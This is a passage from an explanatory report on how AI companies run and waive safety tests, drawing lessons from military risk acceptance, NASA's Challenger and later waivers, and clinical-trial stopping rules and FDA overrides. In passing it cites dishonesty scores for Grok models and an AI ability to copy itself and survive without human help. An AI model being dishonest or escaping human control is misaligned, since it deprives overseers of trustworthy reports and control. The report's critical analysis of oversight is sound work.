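where C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of 1,000. The model passes if *k* is 10 or lower. The chance is 6.6% for exactly 10, 4.7% for 9, 3.0% for 8, and 3.1% for all the lower scores together. These add up to 17.4%, so an unchanged model that is too compliant would pass about one run in six.

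Five new runs make a pass much more likely. The model fails a single run with probability 1 − 0.174 = 0.826, so it fails all five with probability 0.826⁵, or about 0.385. The chance of at least one pass is therefore 1 − 0.385 = 0.615, or about 62%. An executive who reported only the best run would more likely than not report a pass.

| True rate of compliance | Chance that one run passes | Chance that at least one of five passes | Chance that five runs pass when combined (at most 50 of 5,000) |
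|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 82% | Over 99% | 95% |
| 1.0% | 58% | 99% | 54% |
| 1.4% | 17% | 62% | Under 1% |
| 2.0% | 1% | 5% | Almost zero |

The first row shows why a company might honestly want to repeat a test. A model with a true rate of 0.8% is within the limit but would fail a single run 18% of the time. Running the test five times and counting all the results, as in the last column, is fairer. The 0.8% model then passes more often, and the 1.4% model almost never passes.

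These figures assume that the company uses new requests each time and that the model's answers are independent. If the company repeats the same 1,000 requests, luck matters less, because the model may give similar answers again. For example, a model that always complies with the same 14 requests will fail every time. The figures also apply if the company trains five nearly identical versions, all with a true rate of 1.4%, and releases whichever one passes.

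To avoid rerunning a failed test until it passes, the company should fix the number of runs and decide who has the burden of proof before it sees any results. It should then report every run. Statisticians who look repeatedly at the data from a clinical trial have to guard against the same problem. If a run goes wrong for technical reasons, the company can discard it, but it should record the fault and keep the score. After a real fix to the model, the company can start again, because it is then testing a different model.

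For tests of dangerous abilities, counting the best attempt is the cautious choice. In its simulated network attacks, OpenAI counts a scenario as solved if the model succeeds even once in 16 attempts. This makes sense because a real attacker can keep trying. But in a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, reporting only the best run makes the model look safer than it is.

No known case shows a company repeating a test until its model passed, but some models have passed narrowly. xAI's limit on dishonesty was 50%. Gallagher reports that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded it, scoring 71.9%, and that the later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. A one-point margin means little unless readers know how many questions and runs produced the score.

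### Are companies wrong to change their rules?

Companies write safety rules before they know what their models will be able to do, so some of the rules will be wrong. Anthropic, for example, dropped its three-month testing interval because it made teams run frequent tests when they could have been improving their methods. It had also planned to require stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help, but later concluded that the level of this ability it had first chosen did not justify them.

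Following a mistaken rule can waste effort on the wrong protection or needlessly keep a useful product from people. Ignoring the rule is worse, because staff learn that the company doesn't mean what it writes. If the company changes the rule openly and gives its reasons, outsiders can compare the two versions and object. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has defended SB 53 on related grounds, arguing that AI changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards.

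Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but she doesn't want the companies to write them either. She points to financial accounting, where a specialist nonprofit sets the standards and a federal regulator supervises it. No such body exists for AI, and building one would take time. Until then, companies will keep revising their own rules, and they will often have the strongest reasons to do so when a rule is about to delay a launch.

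A company can reduce the suspicion by applying a new rule only to models it has not yet tested. The invented company may have good reasons to raise its limit from 10 to 15, but the model that complied with 14 requests failed under the old limit, so the company should hold it back or sign a waiver. If the old limit was too strict, the waiver will be easy to justify.

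## How do spaceflight and defence programmes waive a requirement?

The US armed forces and NASA both expect to use equipment that falls short of some requirement, so they have detailed rules about who may allow it. In the armed forces, the more dangerous a known hazard is, the more senior the person who has to accept it. NASA has its own system of signatures, much of which it built after losing two space shuttles.

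### Risk levels and ranks in defence

Military engineers rate hazards using the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a standard that dates from 2012 and was amended in September 2023, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing. They judge how severe an accident could be and how likely it is over the life of the equipment. Severity ranges from "catastrophic", for an accident that could kill someone, to "negligible", for one whose injuries would not make anyone miss a day of work. The standard combines the two judgements into one of four risk levels.

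| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The Department of Defense's purchasing rules of November 2013, which appear in Air Force slides published by the defence industry association NDIA (2014), set out who could accept each level of risk. Only the Component Acquisition Executive, the top purchasing official of a service such as the Army, could accept a high risk. A Program Executive Officer, who oversees several programmes, could accept a serious risk, and the programme manager could accept the rest. The programme manager had to document the acceptance before exposing anyone to the hazard. The department's *Engineering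 of Defense Systems* (2020) later absorbed and replaced this part of the rules.

For high and serious risks, a representative of the equipment's users must also formally agree. In the Air Force, this person must hold a rank or civilian position equal to that of the official accepting the risk, according to later slides from NDIA (2015). For a test, the representative comes from the command responsible for the people in danger.

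Suppose fuel in a new armoured vehicle can leak onto the hot engine and start a fire. The fire could kill the crew, so the hazard is catastrophic. Engineers first rate it as occasional, which the standard's appendix defines as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 over a vehicle's life. The risk is high, and only the acquisition executive can accept it. The engineers then add a heat shield, which makes a fire remote, or less likely than 1 in 1,000. The risk is now serious, so the decision moves down to the Program Executive Officer. If they also add an automatic fuel cut-off and judge a fire improbable, or less likely than 1 in a million, the risk is medium and the programme manager can accept it without the users' formal agreement.

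One weakness is that the programme manager also applies the matrix. If the manager's team rated the fire as improbable instead of remote, the decision would fall to the manager. That rating would depend on analysis, because a fleet of 500 vehicles is too small to confirm odds of 1 in a million. If accident reports later reveal a higher risk, someone with the right authority must accept the revised risk, under a passage of the standard quoted by AcqNotes. Two fires among the 500 vehicles, a rate of 0.4%, would make the hazard occasional and return the decision to the acquisition executive.

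OpenAI's framework has no such ladder, so small and large risks go to the same decision-maker.

### The 1983 waiver for Challenger's seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, made by the contractor Morton Thiokol. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed.

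The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, traced the history of the booster joint through NASA's records. In a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed, which could leave the second sealing ring too loose to work. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, accepted in 1982 that it could not rely on the second ring. That December, it reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew.

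The joint no longer met a shuttle programme rule that most systems had to survive one failure and still let the mission end safely. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA officials told the commission that the agency had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead. Weeks denied any connection between the waiver and the flight, and said that people in the programme had considered the booster "probably one of the least worrisome things" they had.

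The waiver had a written justification and the signatures of senior managers, but some of them did not fully believe in the risk they were accepting. Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle programme and took part in the approval, testified that he had still expected the second ring to work unless the parts fit together unusually badly. The waiver does not mention this belief. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol also went on listing the joint as having a backup long after NASA had officially decided that it did not.

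### The launch constraint of 1985

After a flight in February 1984, engineers found that hot gas had eroded the first sealing ring in a booster joint. Thiokol calculated that such erosion could be at most 0.090 inches (2.3 mm) deep, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. Because of this margin of about 5%, Marshall recorded that the problem was no reason to delay future launches.

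In June 1985, engineers took apart another type of joint, at the nozzle of a booster that had flown in April. The first ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded it to a depth of 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The gas had also damaged the second ring, but it held.

Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, responded in July by imposing a "launch constraint". Under NASA's procedures, this was a problem that blocked a launch until someone resolved it or gave sufficient reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived his own constraint for six flights in a row.

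Mulloy's reasoning depended on a better leak test. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings. Mulloy believed that the old test pressure had been too low to reveal a bad ring because putty in the joint could hide the leak, so Marshall doubled the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. But the air also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could later reach the rings. As NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. When the commission asked him, Mulloy agreed that the test was one cause of the holes.

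NASA had a system for reporting such problems to senior managers. In a flight readiness review, contractors first certified in writing that their equipment was ready. Project managers at the NASA centres then reviewed it, followed by the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and finally Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level. The commission found that neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about this constraint, the reason for it, or the six waivers. The readiness papers for Challenger's last flight, a stack several inches thick, did not mention the O-rings.

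In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to help close problems that had long been open. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, recommended closing this one although his team was still looking for a solution. When Rogers asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff logged the request that month and marked the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch.

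Mulloy testified that the closure was a clerical error that had kept the constraint out of Challenger's readiness review, and that he had waived the constraint for that flight too. The dates only partly fit his explanation, because the main review took place on 15 January, eight days before the final entry. The commission concluded that Challenger flew without any record of a waiver or even of an explicit constraint.

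### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected a temperature of 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. The coldest joints on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had left the worst soot behind a first ring in one of the main booster joints. Thiokol's engineers thought cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. A laboratory test had measured how well a squeezed ring sprang back. The ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained contact after ten minutes at 50°F.

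In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay, and Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, the most senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then changed the recommendation from delaying to launching.

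Lund later told the commission why he had changed his mind. In earlier reviews, Marshall had made Thiokol show that its boosters were ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. The evidence was too thin to settle the question, so the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof. The same would be true for many scores in the invented company's test.

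The engineers had stronger evidence than anyone presented. The managers looked only at the flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission added the undamaged flights. Of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or above, 3 had damage in the main booster joints, compared with all 4 of the flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would fall among the seven damaged ones is

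(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.0033,

or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the case, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data. It would still have been a good answer to the NASA managers who said that the evidence was inconclusive.

The launch needed no waiver that night because NASA had no launch rule for the temperature of the joints. In Mulloy's view, launching despite Thiokol's objection broke no requirement, so he could settle the matter at his own level. He did telephone Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to report rough seas where ships were to recover the used boosters. The rough seas breached a written launch rule that was only advisory, but managers had to discuss the breach. Aldrich therefore learned that NASA might lose some parachutes, but not that engineers were worried about the seals.

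### Mistake or management pressure?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident because she expected to find misconduct. She checked three of the most controversial alleged rule violations and found that all three actions complied with NASA's rules (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception after an extra review, although "waiving" a constraint sounded to the commission like ignoring it.

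Vaughan calls the underlying process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found unexpected damage after a flight and at first treated it as a sign of danger. They then analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and set a limit. When the next shuttle came back safely, the decision became a precedent, and the accepted damage became the baseline for judging the next anomaly. Vaughan found "an incremental descent into poor judgment", in which this sequence repeated launch after launch.

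The readiness reviews relied on the information the project sent up, so they did not interrupt this process. Arguments that lasted a day at the lowest level were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top. Vaughan also disagrees with Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, who compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. NASA's engineers relied on calculations as well as past luck, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written many of the earlier risk assessments.

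Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, puts more of the blame on executives. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), an Understanding Society blog post about his 2009 memoir, finds his account persuasive. NASA was considering a second supplier for the boosters and had delayed a large contract, which together could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars. NASA wanted to reach 24 launches a year. McDonald refused to sign the launch recommendation, so his boss, Joe Kilminster, signed it. The commission also found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer".

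Vaughan answers that even NASA's fiercest critics, including McDonald and Boisjoly, never accused anyone of knowingly breaking safety rules that night to keep to the schedule. But managers can give in to pressure without breaking a rule, as Thiokol's executives seem to have done.

Vaughan's theory explains the years before the launch better than it explains the night before it. Seven weeks before the accident, McDonald had written to ask NASA to close the O-ring problem. It would be hard to call him reckless, so his letter suggests how ordinary the damage had come to seem. But by then, some of the engineers who worked most closely on the seals were alarmed. In July 1985, Boisjoly had warned of a "catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan points out that "catastrophe" was a routine category in NASA's risk tables, but Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight.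 Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, told colleagues that the company should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the problem.

Pressure from NASA, their largest customer, probably made Thiokol's executives change their minds within half an hour. Normalisation does not explain that reversal, but it added to the pressure, because years of accepted damage gave NASA's managers the arguments they used against the engineers.

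### What NASA changed after Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle on 1 February 2003, when Columbia broke up on its return to Earth and its seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and NASA had grown used to it, as it had to damaged O-rings.

NASA (2013) acknowledges that the investigation led the agency to set up its technical authorities and to protect dissenting opinions. The technical authorities cover engineering, safety, and health. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, their authority comes from the agency's Administrator through a separate chain from the project managers'. A project manager with a deadline therefore doesn't command the official who judges the technical risk.

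These officials have more power over their own requirements than over a manager's general decision to accept a risk. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, which explain an earlier edition of the rules, a project must follow the officials' direction on those requirements. A project that is refused a waiver must either accept the decision or ask for a review at a higher level.

NASA also tried to stop people from approving their own exceptions, as Mulloy had done in 1985 when he lifted his own constraint six times. An engineer may hold both a technical authority role and a project role, particularly on a small project. Under NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, guidance from the same period, such an engineer could not decide on a waiver unless a second technical authority without a project role agreed. The guidance cites the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work".

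The number of signatures a waiver needs depends on the requirement. NASA's *Waivers and Deviations to Technical Requirements and Standards* (2021) set the procedure at the Armstrong Flight Research Center in California until December 2025. Several engineering managers, up to the centre's chief engineer, had to approve a waiver of the centre's own rules. If the waiver affected safety, the head of the relevant safety branch and the director of safety also had to sign.

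A person who still disagrees can use the formal dissent process. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review. The technical authorities guide the dissent through the system, and it can go up to the Administrator. Until 2020 NASA called this a "dissenting opinion", a term it now keeps for informal disagreement, which it regards as healthy.

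NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, which describe the older version of the dissent process, require dissenters to specifically ask NASA to record and resolve the disagreement. On the night before Challenger's launch, a Marshall manager asked everyone on the line whether they disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation to launch, and nobody spoke. A NASA engineer who disagreed today could force a senior manager to respond, but would still have to speak up first.

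### Starliner

A difficult case for the new system arose in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule had propulsion trouble while carrying two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on its first crewed test flight. As it approached the station, the capsule temporarily lost the ability to manoeuvre fully. The crew regained control and docked.

NASA studied the flight data, ran tests on the ground and decided to bring Starliner back without its crew, although Boeing had been confident that the capsule could carry them home. The decision embarrassed both organisations and extended the astronauts' stay from a planned 8 to 14 days to about nine months. Starliner landed safely in New Mexico that September. The safe landing doesn't show that NASA was too cautious, because NASA had to decide before it knew how the landing would go.

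NASA criticised itself much more strongly in the investigation report it released in February 2026. Its Administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its wish to have two companies able to fly astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions, "especially during and immediately after the mission". The investigators found hardware failures, gaps in the testing that qualified the equipment, mistakes by leaders and a breakdown in culture. According to NASA, these together had created risks inconsistent with its safety standards for human spaceflight.

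Technical authorities and protected dissent had existed for well over a decade by then, but they did not stop the programme's goals from influencing technical decisions. NASA still made the cautious choice when it mattered most, against the interests of a programme it wanted to succeed. It is unclear from the investigation how much the formal system contributed to that choice, since managers who remembered the loss of two shuttles might have made it anyway.

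NASA also declared the flight a "Type A mishap", its most serious class, about a year and a half after the capsule landed. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) notes that this is the same category as Challenger and Columbia. The shared label can mislead, because nobody was hurt on this flight. NASA based the classification on the temporary loss of control, the financial damage and the potential for a much worse outcome. Isaacman published his letter to staff about the findings (NASASpaceflight, 2026), and NASA put a redacted version of the full report online.

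### Artemis II

NASA accepted a known weakness in the heat shield for Artemis II, a mission to send four astronauts around the Moon. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, the Orion capsule's heat shield lost charred material in more than 100 places. In December 2024, NASA announced that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. The agency decided to keep the shield it had already built for Artemis II and change the capsule's path back through the atmosphere. The new path is a compensating control because it is meant to protect the crew without a new shield.

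NASA had a better case for flying the Artemis heat shield than it had for flying the shuttle's O-rings. It investigated the heat shield damage for two years and identified a cause before flying a crew with the same kind of shield, whereas the shuttle kept flying while engineers argued about how the joint worked. Data from Artemis I also indicated that a crew would have survived. But NASA still had to rely on a prediction of how the material would behave on a re-entry path it had not flown, and Thiokol's prediction of the maximum O-ring erosion had been wrong by a factor of nearly two.

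A single flight's result is weak evidence of whether a decision to waive a requirement was sound. Shuttles had returned 24 times before Challenger's last launch, several times with burned seals.

### Signed papers and the decision to launch

NASA had thoroughly documented the weakness in Challenger's boosters. It had a signed waiver for the missing backup and a written launch constraint, and lacked only the record for the final flight. This documentation did not prevent the launch, but Vaughan later used more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents to reconstruct nearly a decade of decisions.

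The recommendation that Kilminster signed made the launch easier, and it did not mention that the engineers still disagreed. At about 5 a.m. on 28 January, Mulloy told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and then resolved it. Lucas also saw the signed recommendation. When the commission asked why he hadn't told Moore or Aldrich that Thiokol had first advised against launching, he said that the document had satisfied him.

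Gene Thomas, the launch director, had neither the waivers nor the engineers' charts in front of him that morning. He testified that if he had known about the 53-degree limit, "we wouldn't have launched".

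## What do clinical trials and drug approvals show about binding rules?

On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers and managers argued about how much evidence it would take to stop it. People who run clinical trials try to settle that question before the trial starts. They write a stopping rule, which defines the interim results that call for ending the trial, and they usually ask an independent committee to watch the data. A company then needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell the drug in the United States. People can depart from the rules at both stages. When senior FDA officials overruled their own reviewers in the cases below, they published signed explanations.

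### Why a trial fixes its stopping rule in advance

A trial that compares a drug with a placebo can last for years, and researchers have good reasons to look at the results before it ends. They should stop the trial if the drug is killing people, or if it is clearly saving lives and should be offered to the placebo group.

But each look at the data is another chance to mistake luck for an effect. If the drug does nothing, researchers who test once at the conventional 5% level will wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. If they look five times at even intervals, test at the 5% level each time, and stop at the first positive result, they will wrongly find an effect about 14% of the time. (Five independent tests would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, but each look includes the data from earlier ones.) The same problem arises when a company retests an AI model until it passes.

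Statisticians compare two groups using *z*, the gap between them divided by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce. In a single test at the 5% level, a result is statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96 in either direction. Imagine a trial of 1,000 patients, half of them on the drug and half on placebo, with the results checked after every 200 patients. At the first check, 55 of the 100 patients on the drug have recovered, compared with 40 of the 100 on placebo. That gives a *z* of 2.12, so the company could stop and announce a success. If the trial continued, the gap might shrink to 43% against 40% by the end, which gives a *z* of only 0.96.

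In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls as the data accumulate. With five planned looks at the data, the boundary at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

| Look | Share of the data | *z* needed to stop | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.85% |
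| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Under this rule, the imaginary trial could stop at the first look only if at least 73 of the 100 patients on the drug had recovered, against 40 on placebo. The overall false-positive rate stays at 5%. The final boundary is only slightly above 1.96, and the trial needs less than 3% more patients than one with a single test.

Stuart Pocock had proposed a different boundary in 1977. SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure* explains that it stays constant across all the looks, and for five looks it is about 2.41. Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early than O'Brien and Fleming's does, but harder to succeed at the end. A final *z* of 2.2 would count as a success under O'Brien and Fleming's rule and a failure under Pocock's. Both rules are sound, but in a case like this, a company that could choose between them after seeing the data could decide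 whether its trial succeeded.

O'Brien and Fleming's table assumes five evenly spaced looks, but real trials rarely keep to that schedule. Patients may enrol slowly, or a committee may want an extra meeting. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this in 1983 with a method called alpha spending, where alpha is the permitted false-positive rate, here 5%. Before the trial, the statisticians decide how much of the 5% they may have used by the time they have any given share of the data. At each look, they calculate how much more they can use and set the boundary to match.

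A common version that resembles O'Brien and Fleming's rule uses less than 0.1 percentage points of the allowed false-positive risk by the time 40% of the data are in, about 0.8 by 60% and 2.4 by 80%, which leaves more than half for the final analysis. The number and dates of the looks at the data can then change without breaking the rule, as long as nobody schedules a look because the results seem promising.

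### What happens if a company ignores a futility rule

A trial can also stop for futility, which means the drug seems unlikely to work. Stopping spares patients a useless treatment and saves money. Futility rules can be binding or non-binding, and trial-planning software, such as the program described in NCSS's *Group-Sequential Analysis for One Proportion*, offers both.

A futility rule ends some trials of useless drugs that would later have produced a positive result by chance. If the rule is binding, statisticians assume that everyone will obey it, so they can count those avoided errors and lower the boundary for success a little. If the rule is non-binding, they don't count them and leave the boundary where it was.

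A trial might check its results once, halfway through, and stop for futility if *z* is below 1. The researchers are interested only in benefit, so they accept a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring that a useless drug works.

| Futility rule | *z* needed at the end | False positives if the company obeys | False positives if it continues anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 1.85 | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Non-binding | 1.96 | 2.0% | 2.5% |

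A company that ignores a binding stopping rule breaks its promise to keep the false-positive rate within 2.5%, because it continues the trial while still using the lower threshold for success that the rule allowed. It can ignore a non-binding rule and stay within 2.5%, but a trial designed with a non-binding rule is slightly more likely to miss a drug that works.

An organisation that expects to make exceptions should therefore choose the non-binding rule and accept a stricter pass mark from the start. AI companies could apply the same reasoning to their own pass marks. If a company sets a lenient pass mark only because it assumes staff will never launch after some other warning, then waiving that warning also undermines the pass mark.

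### The committee sees the data, and the company decides

A company that knew how its drug was performing partway through a trial might change how it ran the rest. Many companies therefore appoint an independent data monitoring committee, which reviews the interim data and advises whether to continue. The FDA strongly recommends a committee if patients are at risk of death or serious illness, but its regulations require one only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent.

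A trial's data monitoring committee is often the only oversight group that knows which patients received the drug and how they fared, according to the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance meant to replace a 2006 version. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, should not see how the treatment groups compare. The FDA considers data unblinded even if the groups are labelled only A and B, so hiding the treatment names is not enough.

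The sponsor usually chooses the committee's members, as OpenAI's leadership chooses the members of the company's Safety Advisory Group. But apart from being paid for their committee work, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. People with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too.

A written charter sets out the committee's questions, the recommendations it can make, its meetings and its criteria for stopping the trial early. The FDA wants every member to agree to the charter before any interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. It may ask to read the charter in advance.

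The sponsor can attend an open session of the committee's meeting, which covers matters such as recruitment. The committee then discusses the comparative results in a closed session with only the statistician who prepared them, and it keeps separate minutes for each session. If the committee has no concerns, it may send the sponsor only the sentence "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." The FDA can ask for the closed minutes after the trial ends. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, also recommended in its 1998 statistical principles that committees keep records of their meetings, including the interim results, for later review.

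Although the committee is independent, it can only recommend stopping a trial, and the sponsor makes the final decision. The stopping rule does not fully bind the committee either, because members also use their judgement. They usually require less evidence to recommend stopping for harm than for benefit, but they may recommend continuing despite signs of harm if the drug also seems to be helping.

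A sponsor that rejects the committee's advice cannot always keep the matter private. If the advice concerns serious side effects, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report them. If there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused an unexpected serious reaction, the sponsor must tell the FDA and the doctors running the trial. The FDA also recommends that sponsors pass on every safety-related recommendation, even if the side effects are not serious. It does not ask this for advice to stop a trial for futility, so a company could reject that advice and the FDA might learn of it only from the minutes.

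AI companies could copy the charter and the minutes fairly easily. Blinding would be harder, because engineers need to see where a model fails to fix it. But a company could withhold a final set of tests from its executives until a separate group had written its recommendation.

### When a monitoring board objected in public

In March 2021, a monitoring board's objection became public within a day. On Monday 22 March, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a large trial, mostly in the United States. The board overseeing the trial told the company and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a US government agency, that it was concerned about the figures. Early on Tuesday, NIAID announced that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information, which "may have provided an incomplete view of the efficacy data", Gale (2021) reported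 for Bloomberg.

The board's letter then reached *The New York Times*. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) reported that the board put the vaccine's efficacy at 69–74%, based on the data available to it. According to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*, AstraZeneca replied that its figure came from a preplanned interim analysis and agreed to work with the board. Two days later the company published an updated figure of 76%.

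The new figure was closer to the company's number than to the middle of the board's range, and the vaccine clearly worked. Still, AstraZeneca had chosen the flattering figure when newer data existed, and only the board was in a position to notice. The board took its objection to a government agency that was willing to speak publicly, which gave the objection far more force than a memo to the company would have had. Some people thought the public row harmed confidence in the vaccine more than a difference of three percentage points could justify.

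The dispute suggests that an advisory body without a veto can still restrain a company if it can report its concerns to someone outside the company. But the dispute was about how AstraZeneca described its results, so it does not show what a board would do if a sponsor refused to stop a dangerous trial.

### Aducanumab

Biogen tested aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, in two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 3,300 patients in total. In March 2019, it stopped both for futility, after an analysis predicted that they would probably fail. The analysis had pooled data from the two trials to predict the remaining results, assuming they would turn out alike.

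After more data arrived than the futility analysis had included, Biogen announced in October 2019 that its EMERGE trial had succeeded after all. Patients on the high dose had declined about 22% less than those on placebo. The same dose had not helped patients in the ENGAGE trial. Biogen argued that the results differed because fewer ENGAGE patients had received the full high dose for long enough, and it applied for approval of the drug.

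Biogen had some reason to revive the drug, since a futility analysis is a forecast and this one rested on a mistaken assumption. But Biogen now knew the results and had to explain why one trial counted for more than the other. If a drug does nothing, the chance that at least one of two trials will show a benefit at the usual significance level is 1 − 0.975², or about 1 in 20. The chance that both will is 0.025², or 1 in 1,600. By relying on EMERGE alone, Biogen was asking the FDA to give up most of the protection against a false positive that a second trial provides.

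In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether EMERGE, a trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven members said no, and the other was uncertain. The agency's own statisticians also objected. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway through "accelerated approval", which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in another trial. For aducanumab, the substitute measure was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA had not asked the committee whether amyloid removal was a good enough substitute, and three members resigned after the approval.

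The FDA published its officials' reasoning and the statisticians' objections, so outsiders could compare them. But a published file can be incomplete. Congressional investigators reported in December 2022 that the agency had not properly documented many of its contacts with Biogen during the review.

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for aducanumab outside clinical trials, and few patients received it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was discontinuing the drug to focus on other treatments. It also ended the confirmatory trial, so that trial will not show whether the FDA was right to approve the drug.

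### Eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal genetic disease that almost always affects boys. Their muscles waste away because they lack a protein called dystrophin, and most eventually need a wheelchair. In 2016 the company Sarepta sought approval for eteplirsen, a drug meant to help some of these boys make a shortened form of the protein. Its main placebo-controlled study included only 12 boys, four of them on placebo.

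An FDA advisory committee narrowly voted against the drug in April. Eric Bastings, a senior FDA reviewer, praised the families who spoke in favour of it but said the data still had to support valid scientific conclusions, according to RAPS (2016), a professional society for regulatory specialists. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve the drug.

Ellis Unger, who headed the office that had reviewed the drug, formally appealed Woodcock's decision in the 27-page *Agency Scientific Dispute* (2016). According to RAPS, he wrote that five FDA offices agreed that Sarepta had not shown the drug to be effective at the dose it studied.

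The scientific dispute was about how much dystrophin is enough. Unger thought a boy would need at least 10% of the normal level to notice any difference. Eteplirsen had raised the average to less than 1%. Woodcock rejected the 10% minimum and said the tests clearly showed more dystrophin in some patients, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*.

The appeal went to a review board led by the FDA's acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio. She reported on it to the commissioner, Robert Califf, in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016). On 16 September, Califf deferred to Woodcock. He wrote that he had no expertise beyond that of the people already involved and that the record contained adequate evidence for her conclusion.

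The FDA then published the file, including Unger's objections and Borio's memo. The file also showed that Woodcock had told the appeals board that rejecting Sarepta's drug could hurt Duchenne drug development, and that she had discussed the company's financial health, which has no bearing on whether the drug works (Pink Sheet, *Woodcock's Consideration of Sarepta Financial Issues Raises Eyebrows*).

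The decision also became a precedent, much as one accepted exception led to the next at NASA. When Sarepta applied for approval of a similar drug, golodirsen, Unger objected to relying on the same unproven measure. The FDA initially refused approval, but another senior official, Peter Stein, granted Sarepta's appeal. Stein also criticised the company for not running eteplirsen's confirmatory trial on time, according to Citeline's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*.

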